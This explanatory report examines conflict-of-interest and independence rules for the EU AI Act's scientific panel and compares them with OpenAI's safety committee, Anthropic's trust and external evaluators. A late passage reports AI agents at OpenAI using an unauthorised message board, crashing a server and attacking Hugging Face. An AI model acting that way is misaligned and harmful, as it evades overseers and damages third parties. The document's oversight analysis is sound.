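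OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. It is less clear who pays for this work. A fee from OpenAI would not by itself make an assessor's staff ineligible for the panel, but it would give them a financial reason to want the relationship to last.

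### What an employer's agreement means for a member

METR does not have a seat on the panel, and because members serve in a personal capacity, it cannot tell Wijk how to vote. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI do not by themselves bar its staff from serving on the panel.

The answer changes if a panel member personally joins the work inside a company. A developer that opens its internal tools to outsiders would normally ask each of them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The bar would probably apply to a member who signed one with Anthropic, as it would to an unpaid red-teamer who did so. Whether it applies to a METR employee on the panel therefore depends mainly on whether they are one of the six people at Anthropic or have signed a similar undertaking elsewhere.

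Having "employee-like" access and using an Anthropic laptop do not make METR's staff employees of Anthropic, since the arrangement would defeat its purpose if Anthropic directed their work.

The two agreements began after the panel took office. A member employed by METR would have to add both to the declaration under question 3, because workspace, equipment and free access to models should count as non-monetary support.

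Serving in a personal capacity protects members from their employer's instructions, but their employer still pays their salary. The agreements could affect the judgement of a member in METR's position when the panel deals with Anthropic or OpenAI.

METR needs access to companies' models to do its work. If the panel issued an alert about a model and the company blamed the panel members from METR, it could give METR less access next time. Those members could see that risk without anyone threatening them. They might also have to judge their own organisation's findings. If METR had reported that a model was safe enough to use inside the company and the panel was considering an alert about the same model, a member from METR who voted for the alert could be contradicting colleagues in public.

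Confidential information creates a more practical problem. A METR employee on the panel might learn from colleagues about evidence that Anthropic removed from a METR report. The employee may not be able to tell the panel about it, but would know exactly which documents the Commission should request. Suggesting that request could breach METR's duty of confidentiality, but if the employee stayed silent, the panel could miss the evidence. METR could reduce this problem by keeping employees who sit on the panel away from confidential material about the companies it examines, though this would be difficult for a small organisation.

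A strict recusal rule would solve most of these problems, but it would severely limit what some experts could do on the panel. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. If its staff had to stay out of every file on a company METR works with, they could take part in few of the panel's files on the largest developers.

The Commission could distinguish between tasks instead. A member whose employer has staff inside a company should not serve as rapporteur or contributor on a file about that company, or take part in the panel's discussion and vote on it. *D & A Pharma* makes any other choice risky. The member could still give evidence at a hearing. For general work on evaluation methods, disclosure is probably enough in most cases, though evaluators have a stake in that work too. METR's best-known measure estimates the length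 of the tasks an AI model can complete, and a recommendation from the panel to use it would benefit METR's reputation. The form asks about intellectual property, but an expert would have to use question 8 to disclose a stake in the success of a freely available test.

The Commission checks those who evaluate models for it more strictly than it checks panel members, so someone employed by an embedded assessor could sit on the panel but have trouble qualifying to test the model of the company where the assessor is embedded. The AI Office has also held a workshop on the independence of external evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

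### Criticism of the panel and of similar bodies

ICCL objected before the Commission had chosen any panel members, so its objections concern the rules rather than the members. More recent criticism concerns organisations that have something in common with the panel.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges relies partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges compares METR with financial auditors, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose accounts they were checking.

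The argument about social ties also applies to the panel, because the declaration form covers a friend or flatmate who works at a developer only under its catch-all question 8. Many people who work on AI safety know each other, and EU officials may not know which friendships to ask about. Close friendships can make someone slow to suspect wrongdoing, although merely working in the same building as a company's staff is weak evidence of bias.

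Gyges's argument about authority applies less well to the scientific panel, because Anthropic can end METR's access but cannot remove anyone from the panel, and a provider that gives the Commission incorrect information risks a fine. An expert from METR may therefore be able to press Anthropic harder as a panel member than as a guest in its offices. METR responds to concerns about its independence mainly through disclosure. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and undertakes to report, in the assessments concerned, any conflicts it cannot mitigate.

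Donors are another concern. Ahmed reported a complaint about the UN's separate AI panel, which has its own members and rules, so it is no evidence against the EU's experts. A similar issue could arise for any EU panel member whose employer depends on donations, because the form has no question about whether a donor has invested in an AI developer.

The European Commission could answer some of these concerns by naming the people who work on each file. When it reported the panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, it did not name the members who contributed, so readers cannot tell whether any of them had declared ties to either company.

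## Independence from the Commission

The rules on jobs, shares and grants protect the panel from the companies that the AI Office regulates, but do little to protect it from the AI Office itself. A researcher with no ties to AI providers may still hesitate to tell the Commission it is wrong, because the Commission chose them and will decide whether to keep them.

The eligibility bar covers only providers. A civil servant in a national ministry that does not provide AI systems can sit on the panel, and so can an academic whose laboratory depends on Commission research grants. The grants are not disqualifying, but they belong on the declaration form under question 3 because the form's definition of a "body" includes governmental organisations.

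### The ban on taking instructions

The main safeguard against official pressure is Article 68(4) of the Act (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under it, members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", including the Commission and national governments, when they carry out the panel's tasks.

The AI Office can choose the subject and timetable of the panel's work, but it may not tell the rapporteur what to conclude. For example, it may ask for advice by March on whether a model carries systemic risk. Under Article 11(2) of the European Commission's implementing regulation, panel members must respond to the secretariat's requests and finish their tasks within the timelines in the rules of procedure.

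The ban on taking instructions binds only the panel's members. The EU treaties give the European Central Bank broader protection. Its decision-makers may not take instructions, and EU institutions and national governments undertake not to try to influence them. Neither Article 68 nor the implementing regulation places a matching duty on the Commission towards the panel. Members also have no designated person outside the Commission to report pressure to. The secretariat monitors compliance with the panel's rules, but the AI Office helps to run the secretariat. A member could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot issue binding decisions.

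The ban also applies only to the tasks in Article 68(3), which do not include evaluating a model for the Commission under Article 92. A person can therefore serve as both an independent adviser and a Commission evaluator in the same month.

### The Commission's powers over members and their work

The Commission sets the number of seats after consulting the AI Board, writes the selection criteria and picks the members. It could use this power to choose experts unlikely to challenge it, but the first panel does not appear to have been chosen that way. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has publicly called for much stronger controls on advanced AI.

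The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair, after the panel recommends candidates by a simple majority of its members. The regulation does not expressly oblige the Commission to accept a recommendation. The Advisory Forum, by contrast, elects its own co-chairs. The choice of chair matters because the Commission must consult the chair before it assigns tasks, and only the chair can ask the secretariat for a public hearing. Under the Commission's call for applications, a hearing also requires the secretariat's agreement. According to Uuk, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, were representing the panel at meetings of the AI Board and the Advisory Forum by November 2026.

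Assigning tasks is probably the Commission's strongest power. It chooses the rapporteur and the two contributors, and the chair cannot veto its choice. If the panel's members disagreed about how dangerous a type of model was, the AI Office could largely determine the advice by choosing which three of them wrote it, without giving anyone an instruction. Some articles of the regulation assign these appointments to the secretariat, but this makes little practical difference because the secretariat is entirely part of the Commission.

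National market surveillance authorities must also request the panel's help through the AI Office, which can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, taking into account the panel's capacity. The Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request and explain any refusal to the authority.

Article 9 limits pay to tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative work unpaid. The fees are unlikely to change anyone's scientific opinion, but by not paying for alerts, the Commission makes the panel more dependent on members' employers. An alert could take weeks to prepare, and in practice the employers would have to pay for that time. A university might accept this more readily than a small institute that relies on donations or on contracts with developers, which could also have its own reasons to prefer that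 its staff worked on something else.

Members serve two-year terms, the first of which ends in mid-2028. The Commission can renew a member's term any number of times, but a chair's only once. The regulation sets no criteria for renewal and does not require the Commission to explain why it has not renewed a term. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, by contrast, serve one non-renewable eight-year term. A single long term would suit the panel badly because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute objected to filling vacancies from the reserve list because people who had not applied earlier might have more recent expertise.

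Members have better protection during a term. The Commission can dismiss them only on legal grounds, such as a breach of the independence or confidentiality rules, and not for giving unwelcome advice.

Under Article 18(1), the panel's rules of procedure may include more specific procedures for issuing alerts. Because the secretariat can veto those rules, the AI Office has a say in how the panel issues alerts to it.

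### What the panel can do without permission

Members may start an alert, or any other panel task, whenever they choose. If 31 of the 60 vote for an alert, the AI Office cannot stop the panel from issuing it. The Commission's draft of October 2024 required a qualified majority, which would have meant 40 votes under a two-thirds rule, for example. The Future of Life Institute objected that this was unnecessary because an alert does not automatically lead to a model's designation as having systemic risk.

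Under Article 12, the secretariat must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, so the AI Office cannot withhold advice merely because it dislikes it. The exceptions are confidential business information, trade secrets and "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is broad. If the panel found that a leading European developer had weak safety practices, an official might argue that publishing the opinion would harm Europe's efforts to catch up in AI. The secretariat would decide, at least initially, whether the exception applied.

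Alerts are not on the publication list. The European Commission's call lists "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts" separately, which suggests that the duty to publish opinions does not cover alerts either. An alert could arguably still count as a kind of opinion, since alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks.

### A document request and an alert, step by step

Suppose in January 2027 four panel members suspect a newly released model can attack hospital networks with very little human help. They start preparing an alert, but there is little public evidence, so they want the provider's test results.

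The four members' first obstacle is that only a rapporteur can request documents, and only the Commission or the secretariat can appoint one. Under Article 7(2), the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for a task. If it does not, the four members can still write the alert, but they cannot request the documents.

If the Commission instead appoints one of the four as rapporteur and 20 members authorise the request, the AI Office has two weeks to decide. If it asks for more information, the request is incomplete until the rapporteur supplies it, so the two weeks start again. The regulation sets no limit on how often the AI Office can do this.

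If the AI Office refuses the panel's request, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received and its decisions, so national governments learn of refusals. Even if the AI Office finds the request justified, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission but doesn't have to. The Commission can then decline to send the request under Article 91. After the provider has answered, the AI Office can still withhold the material on security or confidentiality grounds. If it grants access, the rapporteur must justify any extension.

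In March, after the rapporteur has seen the test results, 33 members vote for the alert. The AI Office again has two weeks from receiving a complete alert, and it can restart the period by asking for more information. It must then launch a measure or close the alert. Asking the provider for information counts as a measure, so the AI Office can keep the case open without committing to a full evaluation.

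| Stage | What the AI Office or the Commission can do | Deadline | Reasons due to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing a rapporteur | Leave the task without one | None | No |
| Assessing a document request | Refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate | Two weeks from a complete request | Yes |
| Sending the request to the provider | Decline to send it | None | No |
| Sharing the provider's answer | Withhold it on security or confidentiality grounds | None | No |
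| Handling an alert | Close it without any measure | Two weeks from a complete alert | No |

The implementing regulation does not require the AI Office to publish any of these decisions. For alerts, the AI Office must inform the AI Board before it launches a measure, but not when it closes the alert. It must therefore give a fuller explanation when it refuses a document request with 20 supporters than when it closes an alert that at least 31 members voted for.

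Under Article 90, as published by the European Commission, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert from the panel. The legislature apparently expected alerts to lead to action, since *Recital 163*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that they "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a recital cannot turn the Commission's discretion into a duty.

The members would have few remedies. The regulation attaches no consequence to a missed deadline, and the panel probably could not sue, because it has no legal personality. Members who gave the provider's documents to a newspaper would breach their duty of confidentiality and could lose their seats. They could still prepare another alert if new evidence appeared. They could also write an opinion about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals in general, without naming the model or using confidential material, and the secretariat would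 ordinarily have to publish it.

So far the panel has worked with the AI Office informally. According to the European Commission, the AI Office presented the priorities on which it wanted scientific input at the meeting on 23 November 2026, and members could propose topics "for discussion with the AI Office". Working informally is normal for a new advisory body, and the members' questions for OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it can be effective. But if officials informally talk members out of an idea, the panel makes no formal request for the AI Office to refuse, and the Board receives no report on one.

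### How much independence an adviser needs

The Commission can argue that an advisory body needs only freedom of judgement, meaning that its members can write what they believe and the Commission cannot dismiss them for it. The Commission, unlike the panel, answers to the European Parliament and the EU courts for how it enforces the Act. If 31 experts could force an investigation of a company, they would exercise public power without that accountability. The panel largely meets the standard of free judgement. Its members have other jobs and earn little from the panel, so a professor who lost a seat would lose access and some prestige but not a livelihood.

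This argument underestimates how members might adapt to the AI Office's preferences without any instruction. Experts join the panel to have influence. If the AI Office closed their first few alerts without explanation, they would have good reason to spend their unpaid time on alerts it was likely to welcome. Members hoping for a second term might do the same.

The danger is greater when the Commission has interests that its experts do not share. In November 2026 Uuk summarised a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement, after failing to win over Donald Trump. At the same time, the Commission was questioning two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. It might one day prefer to delay a case to avoid a quarrel with the US government, while an expert on cyberattacks would have no such reason to wait. There is no sign that the Commission has held back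 for this reason.

The Commission's accountability is a good reason for it to keep the final decision, but not to decide without explanation. In EU medicines law, the European Medicines Agency's opinion is advisory, but Article 10 of the 2004 regulation requires the Commission to attach a detailed explanation when its draft decision differs from that opinion. The scientific panel has no equivalent protection, which is a more serious weakness than the short terms or the small fees.

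### Proposals to publish the AI Office's decisions

Two organisations asked for something similar before the Commission adopted the implementing regulation. On 8 November 2024 ICCL pointed out that the draft set no deadlines for the AI Office to process the panel's requests and did not require its decisions to be made public. It proposed a maximum processing time and a web page where the Commission would publish each decision to grant or refuse a request, with reasons.

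A week later the Future of Life Institute proposed that the AI Office publish a summary of its decision after each alert, while protecting trade secrets. The secretariat would publish the alerts, without details that identified the model or its provider, and would disclose what the rapporteurs and contributors were responsible for. The institute argued that many businesses have products that depend on general-purpose AI models and need to know if a model may soon fall under stricter rules.

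The Commission added the two-week deadlines but not the publication duties. It also kept the references to trade secrets in the rules on document requests. ICCL had wanted to delete those references because professional secrecy already binds members.

Publishing an alert could damage a company that later proved to have done nothing wrong, because alerts rest on suspicion. Publication could also reveal a weakness to attackers or let a provider prepare for an investigation. Removing names would help only a little, since so few companies make the most advanced models that readers could often guess which company the panel meant.

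Delaying publication would solve more of these problems. Once the AI Office has closed an alert, it usually has no investigation left to protect, and it could wait until the provider had fixed any dangerous flaw before publishing its reasons. Even an annual count of alerts and document requests, with their outcomes, would show whether the AI Office regularly turned the panel down. The AI Office could publish this count without a change in the law, because the list in Article 12 does not prevent it from disclosing more. It already has to report to the AI Board on document requests, so it could publish a version of those reports and add the alerts.

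## How the rules compare with those for committees inside developers

The scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a model but cannot stop its release. Some developers have internal safety committees that can block a release. Members of these committees also need independence, but the panel's central rule would not work for them. Outside organisations that test models for developers fall in between, because they are separate companies or charities but need the developer's cooperation and sometimes take its money.

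### What independence means inside a company

A developer, or a body connected to it, appoints the members of its internal safety committee and usually pays them. If the implementing regulation's ban on contracts with AI providers applied to the committee, none of its members could serve.

Company law has a less demanding test. An independent director does not work for the management and has no other tie to the company that could affect their judgement. The fee for sitting on the board does not count. Under Nasdaq's listing rules, for example, directors are not independent if, in the past three years, the company employed them or paid them more than $120,000 in any 12 months, apart from board fees. Owning shares does not by itself disqualify a director, because the rules exist mainly to protect shareholders, and a director with shares gains when the other shareholders do.

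Members of a developer's safety committee need to be free of the shareholders' interests as well as the management's. Delaying a release may cost shareholders a lot of money, so a member with a large shareholding has a reason to approve the release. Anthropic aims to appoint trustees with no financial interest in the company, while OpenAI has agreed to limits on what its committee may consider.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

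OpenAI consists of a nonprofit and a for-profit company that the nonprofit controls. It adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on certain conditions, not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's conditions.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees how safely and securely the company develops and deploys models, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it an effective right to approve what the company does in this area. The committee can make the company reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

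The memorandum's only specific rule about who may serve is that the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, holds the post. The other members may sit on both boards, and the memorandum does not prohibit any member from owning shares in the company, having recently worked there or doing business with it. It requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but lets it decide most of their content.

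The main safeguard is that OpenAI's directors, when dealing with safety and security, may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The rule also covers committee members' decisions.

Under the panel's rules, the Commission tries to keep people with conflicts of interest away from a decision, whereas OpenAI's rule lets them take part but requires them to ignore the conflict. OpenAI's rule is also much harder to check, because an outsider can find out whether a committee member owns shares but not whether the member was thinking about them. A duty to disregard one's own interests would hardly satisfy *D & A Pharma*, but that judgment binds EU bodies, not American companies.

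OpenAI would need such a rule even if no committee member owned shares, because the members serve a nonprofit whose budget for charitable grants depends on the company's value. The nonprofit's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that criticised the restructuring.

The memorandum has a separate independence test for the company's board. Most of the board's directors must be neither employees nor managers, and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The board decides whether a director passes. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who recently joined both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Being a customer is a fairly weak conflict, since a customer can usually switch suppliers and has its own reasons to want a safe product.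 But the group is right to ask OpenAI which directors it considers independent, and by what standard.

### A second director from outside the company's board

When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Both states' attorneys general wanted a second such director within a year, by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain reported in September that OpenAI had not yet named one.

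On 9 September, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop a central method for training language models, announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the Safety and Security Committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) mentions the nonprofit's board but not the company's. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. OpenAI meets that condition if Christiano stays off the company's board.

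California's wording differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the longer-serving directors would have to leave the company's board. California has little reason to insist on this, because a newcomer who sits only on the nonprofit's board also reduces the overlap between the two boards.

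Christiano used to work for OpenAI, the company he now oversees, and left in 2021, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. If he had filled in the scientific panel's declaration form in September 2026, he might not have had to list that job, depending on the month he left. But he would have had to declare any OpenAI shares he still held if they were worth more than EUR 10,000. He does not mention shares or recusal in his statement, and the memorandum does not require him to publish anything about either.

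The appointment also shows that conflict rules can reveal little about a person's independence of mind. Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 15% over the next three years. Someone who writes this when joining a board is unlikely to approve releases just to please management. But he is only one member of the committee, and the rules would have allowed OpenAI to appoint someone much less critical.

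### Financial interests at Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November ahead of its share offering, describes the trust as "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". The trust votes through special shares that carry no economic rights, so their holder does not benefit from Anthropic's profits, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit can benefit from OpenAI's.

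Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly describes the arrangements as designed to insulate trustees from financial interest in the company. This aim is stricter on shares than the scientific panel's rules. A panel member may own Anthropic shares worth EUR 60,000 and declare them, whereas a trustee with the same holding would have a financial interest in the company. But the aim does not cover a trustee's ties to other developers, which the panel's eligibility bar does cover if they involve a job or a contract.

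The words "intended" and "designed" also describe an aim. A prohibition would be clearer, especially if it set a deadline for selling shares that a trustee inherited or received from a former employer.

### Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice

The EU has its own expectations of how providers organise safety oversight. They are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for models with systemic risk. In Commitment 8, signatories undertake to divide responsibility for that risk into four roles:

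- **Oversight** of how the company assesses and reduces risk. This can go to a committee of the board in its supervisory function, or to another suitable independent body, such as a council.
- **Ownership** of the risk. Executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research, manage it.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks how the others manage the risk.
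- **Assurance.** A head of internal audit, for example, tells the supervisory body whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

The clearest independence rule is that the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also be in charge of research, product development or other core business that may create systemic risk. However, that executive still answers to the same chief executive as the people who run those activities.

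Commitment 8 of the Code lets a provider give oversight to its own directors and does not require outsiders. The Code has no rule on the directors' shares, past jobs or other business with the company. If the provider uses a separate council instead, the council must be "independent", but the Code does not define the word for this purpose. External assurance is required only "as appropriate". Smaller providers can give oversight to a single board member.

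The phrase "as appropriate" does constrain developers somewhat, because the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The developer of a highly dangerous model would therefore have trouble arguing that its own auditors were enough. But the developer makes this judgement first, and the AI Office would have to challenge it.

To clarify these duties, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* on 28 October 2026. The paper concentrates on the four roles, where it sees the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a checklist. Providers must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must describe the division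 of roles in the safety framework they send to the AI Office.

OpenAI's conditions go beyond Commitment 8 by requiring the committee's chair to come from outside the company's board and by letting the committee halt a release. Commitment 8 doesn't give overseers the power to halt a release, so a signatory's committee could review every risk report but be unable to overrule the chief executive.

### External evaluators that developers hire

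The Code is stricter about testing. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It can do without them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

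The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider or its associated companies. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, supported by contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

The definition allows payment but prohibits dependence. A testing firm that earned 3% of its income from one developer could afford to lose the contract, while one that earned 60% could not. The Code does not specify the share of income at which dependence begins.

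Dependence on "the Signatory" concerns only one company, whereas panel members must be independent of every provider. A testing firm with five developers as clients therefore depends less on each of them than a firm with only one, but a panel member with five such contracts would have five disqualifying ties.

An evaluator can spread its income across only so many clients. The independent experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. In such a small market, an evaluator that published a damaging report about one provider might worry about how the others would react. It could be independent of each client under the Code's definition and still depend on the industry as a whole.

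Operational dependence is harder to define, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help. The Code requires providers to give evaluators adequate access to the model, information, computing power and time, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Such access cannot count as dependence, or no evaluator would qualify as independent. A sensible test is whether the organisation could continue its work if a given developer stopped cooperating.

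To protect the tests, the Code also forbids the provider from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Evaluators can negotiate further protection. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work there.

These protections are useful only if the provider brings in an evaluator. Not For Private Gain criticises the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the Code and Californian law, because under it the company "may solicit and obtain" outside input but does not have to. An older OpenAI framework had committed the company to working with third parties on evaluations. Weaker wording in a company's own framework cannot reduce its commitments under the Code, but it does suggest how much discretion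 the company expects to have.

### The AI Office's proposed scoring system

In summer 2026 the AI Office began to work out what the Code's definition should mean in practice. At an online workshop on 15 July, it presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It had invited experts to apply and selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part.

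According to the European Commission, participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and criteria for financial and management independence. The feedback was positive overall, with some questions and concerns. The AI Office answered these in a report published on 21 October, which sets out the Office's current views. Those views may change.

A scoring system suits this problem better than the panel's yes-or-no rule, because dependence is a matter of degree. But a good score on one criterion could make up for a bad score on another. An evaluator that earned most of its income from the developer should not pass just because its technical skills are outstanding. The AI Office could prevent this by setting a minimum score for independence that no other score can offset.

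The AI Office selected participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of those it consulted could later be scored themselves. It needed their knowledge of how testing contracts work, but they have an interest in criteria that their own organisations can meet. Academics who study auditing in finance or medicine would have no such interest and could help set the thresholds.

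Very strict criteria could also lead to fewer external evaluations. If few evaluators qualified, a provider could more easily show that it had searched and found nobody suitable, and the Code would then allow it to release the model without an external evaluation. The AI Office therefore has to consider how many evaluators would qualify, much as the Commission did when it filled the panel's 60 seats.

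In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office stated that the workshop was not intended to cover the requirements for the scientific panel or for the experts the Commission can appoint to evaluate models. An evaluator's score would therefore neither qualify its staff for the panel nor remove a member from it.

### The panel, a committee and a hired evaluator

The table uses OpenAI's committee as its example of an internal safety committee and takes the rules for hired evaluators from the Code. Individual contracts may set stricter rules.

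| | Scientific panel | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Hired evaluator under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Commission | The nonprofit's board | The developer |
| Who pays | The Commission, only for tasks that the AI Office requests | No rule on members' pay in California's conditions; the company must supply resources | Usually the developer; donors fund some evaluators |
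| Forbidden ties | Job or contract with any AI provider | Chair may not sit on the company's board | Financial, operational or management dependence on the developer |
| Look-back period | Five years for declaring past jobs; no automatic ban | None | None |
| Public disclosure | Declarations of interests and CVs | No individual declarations required | No individual declarations required |
| Access to information | Must ask the Commission to request documents | Chair attends company board meetings and receives the board's regular information | Adequate access to the model, information and time |
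| Power to stop a release | None | Yes | None |
| Protection from removal | Dismissal only on legal grounds, but no right to a second term | No rule in California's conditions | Depends on the contract |

The rules differ most on access to information. A panel rapporteur cannot see a provider's test results without the Commission's agreement. The chair of OpenAI's committee receives whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else the board receives about AI safety and security. The California Attorney General also made OpenAI agree that the nonprofit can use the company's staff, research and models for free, and that the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two about what the nonprofit reasonably needs.

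### The former employee in each role

The former employee in the example on declarations left a developer in March 2024, still owns EUR 60,000 of its shares, and works at an institute that the developer pays to test its models. They could join the scientific panel, but the Commission should keep them away from that developer's files.

Suppose the developer has a committee with rules like OpenAI's and invites the expert to join in September 2025. The conditions in California's memorandum would not prevent this. The expert could even chair the committee, as long as they stayed off the company's board. The developer's own conflict policy might be stricter, but outsiders would have no published declaration to check against it. Under Nasdaq's test, the expert would not count as an independent director until March 2027, three years after the job ended. To meet Anthropic's aim for its trustees,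 the expert would have to give up the shares straight away.

The expert's current job would be a bigger problem on the committee than either the old job or the shares, because the committee would rely on the work of the expert's own testing team to decide whether a model was safe to release. Panel members can stay out of a file on one company and work on the others. But every file on this committee concerns the same company, so the expert would have to leave the testing team or turn down the seat.

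The expert already has the third role, as a member of a hired evaluator's staff. The first test under the Code is whether the institute depends on the developer, which is judged by how much of the institute's income comes from its contract. The expert's shares are personal and do not make the institute dependent, but its conflict-of-interest policy should deal with them by making the expert sell them or moving the expert to other projects. The Code sets no waiting period after a job at the developer, but a developer and an evaluator can agree on one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

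Selling the shares would help in all three roles and is the easiest step to take, but the developer would still pay part of the expert's salary through the institute.

### Distance from the company and power over it

OpenAI's committee has used its power. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He also testified that the company had not resisted. This is good evidence that the power exists in practice, although it comes from the committee's own chair and gives no details of the models or the reasons. The company may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the committee has not yet asked for anything very costly.

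The panel cannot do anything comparable, since the AI Office can close even an alert that most members support. The committee can also act earlier, because its remit includes models in development, which the AI Act may not cover.

The incidents of summer 2026 show the committee's main weakness. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents at OpenAI had been using an unauthorised message board since 12 May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 7 July, three days after the agents had crashed an internal server, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

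It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If nobody did, the committee could not have used its right to halt the company's work when it mattered most. The chair's right to see what the company's board sees does not help if the news never reaches the board. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. If it has none, members have to rely on the people they oversee to recognise and report problems.

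More distance from OpenAI would not have solved this, since the scientific panel knew even less and most outsiders learned of the breach only when the companies disclosed it. A hired evaluator working inside OpenAI at the time might have noticed the message board, but only if its agreement covered that part of the company. Access and staff matter more for catching a problem early than the absence of financial ties does.

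Independence from the developer matters more after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and one question is whether the committee should have acted sooner. Its members have an obvious interest in the answer. Panel members with no ties to OpenAI or its competitors have no such interest, and they can suggest that the Commission request the committee's minutes or the reports managers sent it.

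A developer's internal committee is the better safeguard against imminent danger if it has its own staff and the power to halt a release. The scientific panel is better placed to judge whether the company and its committee did their jobs. A developer should not be able to cite either body as a reason to do without the other.

### Panel rules that could work inside a company

The panel's rule on public declarations of interests would be the easiest to apply to a developer's safety committee. Committee members could complete almost the same form, including the questions on past jobs, shares and close family. They would also declare their seat on the committee and any fee for it. They should state the value of their shares and stock options too, since they are more likely than panel members to have received them from the company. A developer could introduce these declarations without a change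 in the law.

A developer's internal committee could adopt the panel's ban on jobs and contracts with AI providers, with an exception for the developer itself. Developers already have a commercial reason to exclude a competitor's consultant, who could otherwise read their unreleased test results. The ban would also keep out anyone who might favour a delay because it would help a rival.

The panel's duty to refuse instructions could transfer to developers' committees too. Directors already have to use their own judgement, but a written ban on instructions from management would make pressure easier to recognise. The rule that the Commission may dismiss members only on legal grounds could also transfer. OpenAI must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum has no similar rule for replacing a member. A board could therefore make the committee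 more compliant by replacing its members without changing its powers. A duty to notify the attorney general of each removal, with reasons, would make that harder.

Recusal would work poorly for a committee inside a developer. The panel has 60 members and deals with many companies, so it can usually handle a file without a few of its members. A developer's committee is much smaller, and a member with a financial interest in the company has the same conflict in every decision about the company's models. The company therefore has to remove such conflicts before it appoints someone.

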